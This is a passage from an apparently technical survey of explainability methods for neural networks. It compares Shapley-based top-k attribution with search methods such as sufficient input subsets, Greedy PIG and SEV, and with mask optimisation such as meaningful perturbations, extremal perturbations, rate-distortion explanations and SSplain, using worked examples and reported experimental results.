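Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices: how the method scores a partial input, which baseline it uses, which path it follows, how it samples altered inputs, and how it divides the output between neurons if it passes credit backwards through the network. Each method makes only some of these choices. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, and impossibility results show that no method can have every property one might want.

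They therefore ask authors to report the assumptions behind an attribution along with the scores, and they propose a ten-item checklist. For Shapley values, authors should specify how they defined a missing feature. If a paper applies the top-k rule, readers also need to know k and whether the ranking used absolute values.

### Why the highest scores can make a poor subset

The two words in the review with the highest Shapley values are "excellent" and "superb". Keeping only these two words gives a class score of 0.7, while keeping "excellent" and "cheap" gives 0.9. The Shapley values are correct. "Excellent" and "superb" together add 0.6, and either would add the same amount alone, so the method splits the credit equally between them. But "superb" adds nothing to an explanation that already includes "excellent".

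Lundberg and Lee used a similar case in a study of how people divide credit. Three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns $5 because only its best result counts. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's divisions matched Shapley values much better than they matched the other methods in the study, so giving the second man $2 probably seems fair. But the smallest team that earns $5 is the first man alone.

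Other ways of scoring the words don't solve the problem if they give interchangeable words equal scores, a property that makes Shapley values a fair way to share credit. If "cheap" scores below the other two, the top two words are "excellent" and "superb", which is the wrong pair. If "cheap" scores above them, it is the top single word, but it keeps only 0.3 when either of the others would keep 0.7. So unless all three words tie, the top-k rule fails to find the best subset for a budget of either one word or two.

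More synonyms can push all of them down the ranking. If the review had four interchangeable words instead of two, each would get 0.15, and "cheap" would come first with 0.2. LIME's Lasso step doesn't reliably prevent this. Lasso often keeps only one of two features that appear together, but LIME removes words at random, so "excellent" and "superb" don't consistently appear together in its samples.

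The top-k rule can also fail when features work only in combination. Suppose two words add 0.5 together and nothing separately, while a third word always adds 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. The two highest-scoring words include only one of the pair, so they add 0.3, while the pair would add 0.5. No fixed ranking can give the best selection of both one word and two words, because the best single word is not part of the best pair.

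*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a stronger objection, that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A subset of features is strictly sufficient if its values guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take, and the paper calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal subset of this kind. Suppose a model with two yes/no columns outputs 1 for every row except (0, 1), and we want to explain its output for (1, 1). The first column's value guarantees an output of 1 and the second's doesn't, so the second column is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the second column still has a Shapley value of −1/8, because setting it to 1 while the first is unknown lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2. The second column does affect the model's output, but its Shapley value doesn't help identify a minimal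 sufficient subset.

The same concern applies to choosing variables for a whole dataset. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values are unreliable for selection because they can give weight to irrelevant variables. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good subset.

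### When the top-k rule is optimal

The top-k rule gives the best subset when effects are additive, meaning that each feature adds the same amount w_i to the class score whichever other features are present. If a subset of size k left out a feature with a larger w_i than one it included, swapping the two would raise the score. The best subset of size k therefore consists of the k features with the largest w_i.

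Sorting the features then solves all three versions of the selection problem. With a budget, the solution is the highest-scored features up to the limit, excluding any with negative effects. With a threshold, it is the top features, added in order until the score reaches τ. With a penalty, it is every feature with w_i above λ. Shapley values equal w_i in this case, as do integrated gradients along a path from no features to all of them. RISE gives the features the same order if it samples enough masks.

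The rule can work without strict additivity. Logistic regression, for example, adds up the effects of its features and converts the total to a probability. A larger total always gives a larger probability, so ranking features by what they add to the total still works. More generally, the rule works if replacing a lower-ranked feature with a higher-ranked one never reduces the score. The review doesn't meet this condition, since replacing "cheap" with "superb" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7 when no other word is kept, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 when "excellent" is also kept.

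Outside such cases, the individual scores can be hard to interpret. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values are of limited use for models that aren't additive. For example, suppose a model multiplies d independent columns, each with an average of zero. Removing any column makes the average output zero, so each column gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. Because the scores are all equal, they can't determine which k columns to keep.

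A simple precaution is to run the model on the subset that the top-k rule selects, which takes one more evaluation with a fixed replacement. For "excellent" and "superb", the model would return 0.7, below the full review's 0.9. This check would not show that another pair reaches 0.9. Finding that pair requires comparing subsets directly.

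## Searching for a small sufficient subset

Search methods compare subsets by running the model on each one. They can't try every subset of a realistic input, so each method needs a way to choose which ones to try.

### Removing features until none are left

Carter and colleagues call their method sufficient input subsets (SIS). It starts from the full input and works backwards:

1. Try removing each remaining feature, find the removal that leaves the class score highest, and make it permanent. Repeat until no features are left.
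2. Starting from nothing, put features back in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the class score reaches the threshold τ. These features are one sufficient subset.
3. Remove that subset from the input. If the rest still scores at least τ, repeat steps 1 and 2 on it. Otherwise stop.

In the invented review with τ = 0.9, removing "excellent" or "superb" leaves a score of 0.9, while removing "cheap" leaves 0.7. We break the tie by removing "excellent". "Superb" alone scores 0.7 and "cheap" alone scores 0.3, so we remove "cheap" next and "superb" last. We then add the words back in reverse order. "Superb" scores 0.7, and adding "cheap" raises the score to 0.9, which gives {b, c}. Only "excellent" is left, and it scores 0.7, below τ, so the search stops.

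With τ = 0.7, the removal order is the same, but rebuilding stops at {b}. The other two words still score 0.9, so a second round runs and finds {a}. "Cheap" alone scores 0.3, which is below τ, so the search ends with two subsets.

At the higher threshold, {a, c} would have been as good as {b, c}. SIS does not report it because its subsets never share a feature, which keeps the number of subsets small.

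Carter and colleagues want the collection of subsets to meet three criteria: each subset scores at least τ on its own, no smaller subset within it does, and the rest of the input scores below τ once the whole collection is removed. The algorithm has two guarantees that cover most of what these criteria require.

Dropping any single feature from a subset is guaranteed to take its score below τ, because the search always dropped the feature whose removal left the highest score. If dropping that feature took the score below τ, dropping any other would have too. Removing the whole collection is also guaranteed to take the score below τ, provided some features remain outside it.

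The first guarantee is weaker than the second criterion because it covers only one feature at a time. Suppose another model gives the review "not bad, good" a score of 0.9, "good" 0.8, "not bad" 0.5, and "not good" and "bad, good" 0.4 each. "Not" and "bad" score at most 0.2 alone. With τ = 0.7, SIS removes "good" first, because "not bad" is the highest-scoring pair, and so never tests "good" alone. It returns all three words, although "good" alone is sufficient.

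SIS meets all three criteria for some kinds of model, including those that add up weighted features and pass the total through an increasing function, as logistic regression does.

Carter and colleagues prefer searching backwards to adding the most useful feature at each step, because a backward search starts with all the interactions intact. In the earlier example, two words add 0.5 together and nothing separately, and a third word always adds 0.3. If the empty review scores 0.1 and τ is 0.6, SIS removes the third word first and returns the pair. A forward search picks the third word first, so it needs all three words to reach the threshold.

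The drawback is the number of evaluations. For p features, the first round takes p(p + 1)/2, and finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k. Finding one subset therefore takes 5,050 evaluations for a 100-word review and almost 1.3 billion for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. A graphics processor can run all the trial removals within a step in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the total work.

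Carter and colleagues tested networks for beer reviews, handwritten digits and DNA, and replaced removed features with their average values. On the beer reviews, they took as many top-ranked words from LIME and integrated gradients as SIS had selected, and these subsets often fell well short of the 0.85 threshold. When they added words from each ranking until the subsets reached the threshold, the subsets were much larger than those from SIS.

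This comparison measures exactly what SIS searches for, so the DNA experiment is more informative. It covered 422 datasets, each with its own network for predicting whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The subsets from SIS matched known binding patterns more closely than those from the other methods.

### Adding image regions one at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, make the search affordable for photographs by choosing among regions and working forwards. They cut the image into a grid of patches, sort the patches with an existing attribution map, and group patches of similar rank into regions. A bird photograph has 25 regions and a face has 98. Starting from an empty image, they repeatedly add the region that most increases an objective F, the sum of four scores:

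- The confidence score measures how certain a separately trained network is about an image that contains only the chosen regions. Its formula is 1 − K/Σ(e_i + 1), where K is the number of classes and e_i is the evidence the network finds for class i.
- The effectiveness score adds up, over the chosen regions, the distance from each one to the most similar other chosen region. It discourages the search from choosing near-duplicates.
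- The consistency score is the similarity between the network's internal features for the chosen regions and a target, which is either the features of the full image or the classifier's weights for one class.
- The collaboration score is one minus the same similarity for the image without the chosen regions.

The consistency score rewards regions that are sufficient, and the collaboration score rewards regions that are necessary.

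Chen, Zhang and colleagues justify the greedy search with a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. F is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and i is outside B,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B)

The score of the invented review has this property. "Superb" adds 0.6 to an empty review and nothing to one that contains "excellent", while "cheap" always adds 0.2. A greedy search picks "excellent" and then "cheap", and no other pair scores higher. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is submodular and adding a feature never lowers it, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of features.

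Neural networks can easily break the condition. If two words have an effect only together, each adds nothing to an empty review but 0.5 to a review that contains the other, so returns increase. If the third word adds 0.01 instead of 0.3, a greedy search for two words picks it first. Neither of the other words then adds anything by itself, so the total gain is 0.01, which is 2% of what the pair would have given.

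*Less Is More* offers a proof that its objective is submodular, but the proof assumes each region is so small that the network responds to it almost linearly. In the bird experiments, each region covers 4% of the image. The proof also assumes that every added region helps the explanation. Without that assumption, the effectiveness score alone is a counterexample. Two regions at distance 1 score 2, and adding a near-copy of the first, at distance 0.1, lowers the total to 1.2. Adding a second near-copy then raises it to 1.3. Adding that second near-copy to the original pair alone would have lowered the score by 0.8, so it contributes more to the larger set than to the smaller one.

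Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same authors, drop the claim in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*. They use a similar objective without the effectiveness score, and say they don't assume strict submodularity for every model and input or rely on the guarantee. Carter and colleagues had already called such assumptions inappropriate for learned functions.

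The greedy search can still work well without a guarantee. Chen, Zhang and colleagues evaluated it with insertion and deletion curves, which track the class score as regions are added or removed in order of importance. On the bird photographs, starting from the attribution map of the strongest existing method they tested, the search raised the insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered the deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061 (lower is better). On one of the two face datasets, the gains were 1% or less. The attribution map matters a great deal, since the best insertion score on the birds was 0.690 when they used plain square patches instead.

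The search helped more with misclassified images. For 400 misclassified bird photographs, Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for regions that supported the correct species. The highest confidence in the correct species, over all subset sizes, averaged 0.45 with the search and 0.25 with the original attribution map. They interpret the regions left out as the cause of the error. That may be right when the network relied on a misleading background, but a search that directly optimizes the correct class's score will tend to find some regions that raise it, even if the regions left out didn't cause the error.

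Jiao and colleagues use the search to change the model. They record which regions it selects in a photograph, flip or rotate the photograph, and train the network so that the search would select the corresponding regions in the same order. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between explanations before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. The insertion score also rose, from 0.45 to 0.68, but the training had rewarded the network for responding strongly to small sets of regions.

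### Recomputing the scores after each choice

An attribution method can also search for a subset if it updates its scores as it selects features. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) does this with integrated gradients, here called path integrated gradients (PIG). It computes the scores, keeps the highest-ranked features, and fixes them at their real values in the baseline. It then computes new scores for the remaining features and repeats.

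In the review, integrated gradients first gives "excellent" and "superb" 0.3 each and "cheap" 0.2. If we keep "excellent", a stays at 1 along the new path. The gradient for "superb", 0.6(1 − a), is then zero everywhere, while "cheap" still gets 0.2. We therefore choose "cheap" second, and the pair scores 0.9. Axiotis and colleagues prove that plain integrated gradients gives equal scores to exact copies of a feature, so enough copies can fill all the top places. Fixing one copy reduces the scores of the others to zero.

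The comparison used 1,466 ImageNet photographs, with 2,000 gradient steps for integrated gradients and 100 rounds of 20 steps for Greedy PIG. The area under the curve of median class score against number of kept features was 0.85 for Greedy PIG, 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.44 for the best of three other variants. In node classification on three graphs, Greedy PIG could remove more than half of the edges with a negligible effect on accuracy.

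A subset chosen this way can score higher than the full input, particularly when the model was unsure. Axiotis and colleagues therefore offer another objective, which is to find a subset that reproduces the model's probabilities for all classes. They also note that their method doesn't suit someone who wants every redundant feature to receive credit.

### The shortest explanation for a table row

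Tables often have few enough columns for an exact search over small subsets. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a row with a reference row of typical values, such as column averages, for which the model makes the opposite decision. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the smallest number of columns that must change to flip the decision. SEV+ changes columns of the reference row to the original row's values, so it gives the size of the smallest sufficient subset. SEV− changes columns of the original row to the reference values, so it gives the size of the smallest necessary subset.

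In their example, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. She rents her home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and finished high school. The reference applicant has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000, and is low risk. Raising the reference applicant's loan above $10,000 is enough to make him high risk, so SEV+ is 1. Reducing the real applicant's loan would make her low risk only if she also had the mortgage or the degree, so SEV− is 2.

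A breadth-first search finds both numbers by trying each column alone, then every pair, and so on until the decision flips, so it can't miss a smaller answer. With 20 columns, there are only 1,350 subsets of up to three columns. Sun and colleagues found that most classifiers they trained on real data had average values below about 3, and the search usually took milliseconds. A restricted version of SEV− leaves out columns such as age, which an applicant can't change.

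They also train models to have low SEVs. To lower SEV+, they find the single column that raises the reference's score most when set to the row's value. They reward the model for that score only up to the decision threshold, because the decision has already flipped beyond it.

### Search and top-k at the same budget

These methods often need more model evaluations than attribution methods, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same number. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. They explained the predictions of BERT, a language model they had trained for text classification, on 500 test inputs from each of six datasets.

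Their best method, Parallel Local Search, runs ten searches from random subsets of the permitted size. Each search tests a neighbouring subset it hasn't tried and moves there only if the result is better. They also included random search, which tries random subsets and keeps the best one. The table gives the fall in class score, in percentage points, when BERT receives only the selected words, averaged over subsets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A smaller fall is better.

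| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, top-k | 43.8 | 20.8 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| LIME, top-k | 20.0 | 2.2 | −16.1 | −0.2 | −5.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | −0.6 | −17.1 | −1.5 | −7.4 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | −1.2 | −20.8 | −2.0 | −10.2 |

Random search beat LIME on all five datasets. This should worry anyone who uses the top-k rule to find sufficient subsets, though the search methods had an advantage because they directly optimized the metric in the table. When Hase and colleagues instead measured how far the score fell without the selected words, LIME beat random search on three of the five datasets, but Parallel Local Search still beat LIME on all five.

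The numbers are negative because BERT was more confident with a few words than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues suspected that masking caused part of this, since BERT's training for the task had included few or no masked texts. They trained new models on full texts and on copies with at least half of the words removed at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points.

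Sufficient subsets then became harder to find on SNLI, where the result for random search worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. The other datasets changed much less on this measure, but on all five, removing the words that random search selected lowered the score by less than before. Hase and colleagues conclude that a search can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme when masked inputs are unlike the model's training data.

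They object that the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They don't claim that the cause of a score change is ambiguous in an ordinary model, since the replacement plainly caused it.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied SIS to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. With the confidence threshold τ at 0.99, the average sufficient subset contained less than 5% of the pixels, and the examples looked meaningless. The paper calls it overinterpretation when a model confidently assigns a class based on parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

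To test this more systematically, they kept the last 5% of pixels that backward selection removed from each image and replaced the rest with the average value. They then trained new networks on these nearly empty images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random pixels. The results for one architecture, ResNet18, were:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 95.2% |
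| full | selected 5% | 94.8% |
| full | random 5% | 10.1% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 95.0% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 images from only the selected 5% of the pixels in each were right 19% of the time on average. The networks trained on full images were slightly more confident in their predictions from the selected pixels than from the complete photographs.

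ImageNet photographs were too large for the original search, so Carter, Jain and colleagues used gradients to rank all the remaining pixels at once and removed them in batches. An Inception network needed 9% of an image's pixels on average to be 90% confident. Many of these pixels were near the borders, away from the object. In a picture of a pizza, they mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table.

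Carter, Jain and colleagues interpret this as a fault in the models, which SIS correctly exposes. They argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them can classify new images. A model can use these patterns without lowering its benchmark score. On this view, a sensible-looking explanation would be misleading. They also found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images.

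Carter, Jain and colleagues tested two remedies for overinterpretation and judged them by whether the sufficient subsets grew, since people classified larger subsets more accurately. Averaging the outputs of several networks enlarged the subsets and improved accuracy. Input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing, also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. A network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input still showed overinterpretation. The researchers consider both remedies partial and think the training data need to improve.

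The other explanation is that masking creates the effect. The networks had never seen a photograph with 95% of its pixels replaced by one colour, and the search picks whichever pixels keep the score high on such images. Hase and colleagues' results make this plausible, although they concern text, not the CIFAR-10 experiments. The overinterpretation paper also contains slight evidence for it. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained separately on the same data, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter, Jain and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns that a network could learn, but the result would look much the same if each network's response to nearly empty images depended on its random initial weights.

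The retraining experiment doesn't show how much of the 95% accuracy comes from the pixels themselves and how much from the way the network chose them. The original network selected pixels from each test image using the complete image and its own predicted class. The choice of pixels can therefore encode that prediction, and a new network can learn the code, much as a predictor could learn to read commas and full stops. Randomly chosen pixels can't encode the prediction, so the 51% accuracy with them shows that scattered pixels do contain information about the class.

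On either reading, the networks make confident predictions from very few pixels, which is a fault if they may receive such images. The dispute is over whether the same pixels drive the prediction for the complete photograph. SIS can't determine this, because it tests each subset with only one replacement for the other pixels, and proving sufficiency would require covering every possible replacement. Training image networks on heavily masked photographs, as Hase and colleagues did with text, would be a useful test. If the tiny subsets disappeared, masking would be the more likely cause. Input dropout is a mild version of this training, but its results fit both readings, since it could disrupt spurious patterns as well as make masked images more familiar.

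## Optimizing a mask over the pixels of one image

Backward selection is too slow for a photograph's 50,176 pixels. Gradient descent can adjust every pixel at once, with one forward and one backward pass per step. But it needs quantities that vary continuously, and keeping or removing a pixel is a yes-or-no choice. Mask methods therefore relax the choice and let each mask value m_i be any number from 0 to 1. If x̃ is a fully altered copy of the image, such as a blurred one, the model receives

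x_m = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̃

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 is 30% original and 70% replacement. The gradient of the class score with respect to the mask gives the rate at which the score changes as each original pixel returns. Some graph methods relax the choice of edges in the same way.

The relaxation makes the search fast, but the search can stop at a poor answer. The invented review's score is 0.1 + 0.6(a + b − ab) + 0.2c, where a, b and c are the mask values for "excellent", "superb" and "cheap". If we subtract a size penalty of 0.1(a + b + c) and start with every word fully kept, "cheap" stays at 1 because it adds 0.2 to the score and only 0.1 to the penalty. "Excellent" and "superb" each add nothing to the score while the other is fully present, so their values fall at the same rate until both reach 5/6, where their gradients are zero and the search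 stops. The score is then 0.88 and the mask values total 2.67, whereas keeping just "excellent" and "cheap" gives a score of 0.9 with a total of 2. If the two synonyms had started at slightly different values, the search would have dropped one of them and reached a score of 0.9.

### Meaningful perturbations

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define two versions of the problem, which they call games:

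- **Preservation game:** maximize s(x_m) − λ Σ m_i.
- **Deletion game:** minimize s(x_m) + λ Σ (1 − m_i).

The preservation game is a search for a small region that is sufficient for the prediction, and the deletion game is a search for a small region that is necessary for it. In both, λ sets the penalty for a larger region.

Without further restrictions on the mask, gradient descent often solves the deletion game with an adversarial mask, a fine pattern that disrupts the network without removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and added sharp artifacts to the sky.

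This happens because the mask has so many free values. Suppose a small change to one value moves the class score by only 0.00001. Random changes to all 50,176 values would mostly cancel out, but changes that follow the gradient add up and move the score by about 0.5. Constant colours and random noise make such patterns easier to produce than blurring does, because they create sharp contrasts.

Fong and Vedaldi restrict the mask in three ways. They optimize a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it smoothly, which leaves 784 free values. They shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern can't depend on exact alignment. They also penalize differences between neighbouring mask values. The deletion game becomes

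minimize E[s(x_m)] + λ₁ Σ (1 − m_i) + λ₂ Σ |∇m_i|^β

where E averages over the random shifts and ∇m_i is the change in the mask from pixel i to its neighbours. They usually set β to 3, which favours gradual edges. Along one row of the mask, a single jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while ten steps of 0.1 cost 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. Each mask took 300 iterations on GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

The masks exposed some odd associations. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi found more spoons than jars in the training images they checked for that class. On a picture of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

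They also checked whether the masks were still adversarial by blurring them further, reducing them to on-off shapes, and applying them to 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour as the replacement. The class score fell quickly with each replacement, although the masks had been optimized with blur alone. A fine pattern tuned to one replacement would probably not have lowered the score after these changes.

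Smoothness also limits what a mask can reveal. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts explain part of a network's behaviour, but they want to describe how it behaves on normal images. Carter, Jain and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the scattered pixels SIS selects are real evidence that the network uses. If they are right, a smooth mask can't show that evidence and will outline a sensible-looking object instead.

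### Fixing the area

The three terms of the 2017 objective have no common unit, so masks made with different values of λ₁ and λ₂ are hard to compare. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaces the size penalty with a fixed fraction a of the image to keep, and looks for the mask of that area with the highest score.

To keep the mask at a chosen area, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, where the fraction of ones equals that area. For example, if a five-pixel mask has a chosen area of 40% and sorted values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the sum of squared differences, 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Reducing it pushes the top two values towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the penalty also makes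 the mask nearly binary. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the run, which makes the area close to a hard constraint.

A blurred mask would be smooth, but blurring conflicts with the goal of a binary mask. Averaging the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the kept pixel is now only half kept. Fong and colleagues use max-convolution:

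m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) × m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing, and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. If k is 1 at the centre and 0.5 one pixel away, the same row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. A value of 1 stays at 1, and the mask can't change faster than k does, so an isolated pixel grows into a small disc. In practice the method uses a softened maximum, because the gradient of a true maximum reaches only one pixel at a time.

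The last step is to compare masks of different areas. For VGG16, another image classifier, Fong and colleagues optimize separate masks covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 steps each, or 9,600 steps per image. The explanation is the smallest mask for which the masked image scores at least as high as the complete image. The score here is the network's raw output for the correct class, before conversion to a probability.

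In their example, a photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. The rest of the photograph may contain evidence for other classes, or, as with the tiny subsets from SIS, the masking itself may have raised the score. When they instead optimized a region to delete, blurring about 20% of the image lowered the score roughly as far as blurring all of it.

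Fong and colleagues also expected larger masks to score at least as high as smaller ones, up to the area that restores the full score. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, but the test is easy to pass with only six areas. If a mask covering 20% of the image restores the full score, the test compares only the 5% and 10% masks, and if 10% is enough, it compares nothing.

### Would a smaller mask do?

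Fong and colleagues say that one extremal mask is informative about a family of masks, because any smaller mask must fall short of the original score. That follows from their definition, which assumes that the optimizer finds the best mask for every area. The actual procedure tries only six areas, so if the smallest sufficient mask for the porcupine covers 15% of the image, the procedure returns one that covers 20%.

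The claim also covers only smooth masks and one replacement. Max-convolution rules out scattered pixels like those that SIS selects, however well they score.

Even within the permitted masks, gradient descent may find only a local optimum, a mask that small changes can't improve. Suppose two words add 0.5 to the score together and nothing separately, and there is a penalty of 0.1 for keeping each word. If both mask values start at 0.1, each has a gradient of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, so both fall to zero. If both start at 1, the maximum, each has a gradient of 0.4 and stays there, and the score after penalties is 0.3 higher than with neither word.

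There is some evidence of this on photographs. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) trains a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and a target area and outputs the mask value. One network covers all areas, so its masks change gradually as the area grows. The original method optimizes the mask from scratch for each area, so the mask can jump to a different region. For some images, different random starting weights led to masks that did not overlap. A single run therefore can't show that no smaller mask exists, though this result doesn't prove that one did.

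Byra and Skibbe find several separate explanations of one prediction, much as SIS does, by repeating the search with a penalty for overlap with earlier masks. Some masks covered the object, and others covered textures or surroundings that usually accompany it.

The area of an extremal mask is a useful upper limit on the smallest area that restores the score under the chosen blur, because running the network on the masked image confirms that the mask restores it. The method cannot establish that the mask is the smallest region sufficient to do so.

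### Rate-distortion explanations

A search that only maximizes the score has no reason to stop at the original prediction. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, instead measure how far the output moves in either direction. They keep the features in S, fill in the others at random, and define the distortion as

D(S) = E[½(s(x) − s(y))²]

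where y is the partly random input and E averages over the random fillings. The name comes from data compression, where a shorter description (a lower rate) usually means a less accurate reconstruction (a higher distortion). Here the rate is the number of features kept.

Suppose each removed word of the invented review is present or absent with equal probability. Keeping "excellent" and "cheap" gives a distortion of 0, because the score is 0.9 whether or not "superb" appears. If we keep only "excellent", the score is either 0.9 or 0.7, so the distortion is ½ × ½ × 0.2² = 0.01. Keeping no words gives a distortion of 0.07. We therefore need two words if we allow no distortion, but only one if we allow 0.01.

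For images, Macdonald and colleagues relax the selection to mask values between 0 and 1 and minimize D(m) + λ Σ m_i. This relaxation tends to produce partial values. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution to the distortion shrinks with (1 − m_i)², so a mask value of 0.5 removes three quarters of that contribution for half the penalty of a value of 1. For any λ above zero, no pixel reaches exactly 1. The finished mask is therefore better suited to ranking pixels than to marking a definite subset, and Macdonald and colleagues use it as a ranking in their experiments.

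Averaging over random fillings would normally take many model evaluations at every step. Macdonald and colleagues avoid this by passing an approximate mean and variance through the network, treating each layer's values as normally distributed. Gradient descent then leads to a stationary point, where the gradient gives no further improvement. They don't claim that this point is the best solution.

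They also prove that the smallest sufficient set of features is hard to find, even approximately. Keeping all d features is always a valid answer, and it is at most d times as large as the smallest one. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a classifier that has a small sufficient set if the puzzle has a solution and only very large ones otherwise, so a good approximation would show whether the puzzle has a solution. This is a worst-case result about specially built classifiers, and trained image networks may be easier.

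In their experiments, Macdonald and colleagues started from random images, restored the original pixels in order of importance, and measured the distortion as they went. They averaged the results over 50 images per dataset. On handwritten digits, their method reduced the distortion faster than SHAP, LIME and the other methods they compared. On colour photographs, it reduced the distortion fastest when few pixels were restored, but other methods did better at some larger numbers of pixels.

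*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) fixes the total mask size in advance, which removes the need to tune λ, as fixing the area did earlier for extremal perturbations. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) lets the mask act on representations of an input other than its pixels.

### A mask for blood vessels

A mask shaped like a smooth disc fits poorly when the evidence lies along thin lines, such as blood vessels. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies, and doctors judge its severity by how wide and twisted the blood vessels in the retina are. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier for this disease whose inputs show only the vessels, on a black background. It finds a mask that minimizes the classifier's error plus a smoothness penalty, under three constraints: at most a set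 number of pixels are non-zero, every value lies between 0 and 1, and only vessel pixels can be selected.

Counting non-zero pixels has no useful gradient, so they use a method that handles the constraints separately, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the mask and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to reduce the error and the roughness, with a penalty for moving away from the copies.
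2. Make each copy obey one constraint. In one, keep the largest values up to the limit and set the rest to zero. In the other, clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Add the remaining differences between the mask and its copies to a running total, which pulls them closer together in the next round.

The classifier was trained on 5,561 images, and Sunger and colleagues explained its output on 100 test images, running 50 iterations for each. SSplain did better than nine other methods when the researchers inserted or deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured the classifier's accuracy. The pixels it selected also formed longer connected stretches of vessel and matched wide and twisted vessels more closely.

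Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because SSplain can select only vessel pixels, while most of the other methods can also rank black background pixels highly. Sunger and colleagues partly correct for this by also comparing the methods after inserting equal amounts of vessel. The sparsity limit was loose, allowing half of the vessel pixels, and stricter limits gave worse results. On a dataset of clothing pictures, two simpler methods beat SSplain on deletion but did much worse on insertion.

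The explanation also depends on the starting mask. SSplain begins with values proportional to each pixel's brightness. In the supplementary material for *SSplain*, starting from a mask of all ones gave explanations that were less sparse and less smooth, even after 400 iterations, and that scored lower on vessel width and twisting. So some of the agreement with doctors' criteria comes from the starting mask, not from the classifier, although randomizing the classifier's weights did change the explanations.

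SSplain took 29.9 seconds per image and extremal perturbations took 222.4. But extremal perturbations ran for 400 iterations, and both methods took about 0.6 seconds per iteration. LIME took 27.9 seconds with 200 altered images.

### Masks for vision transformers

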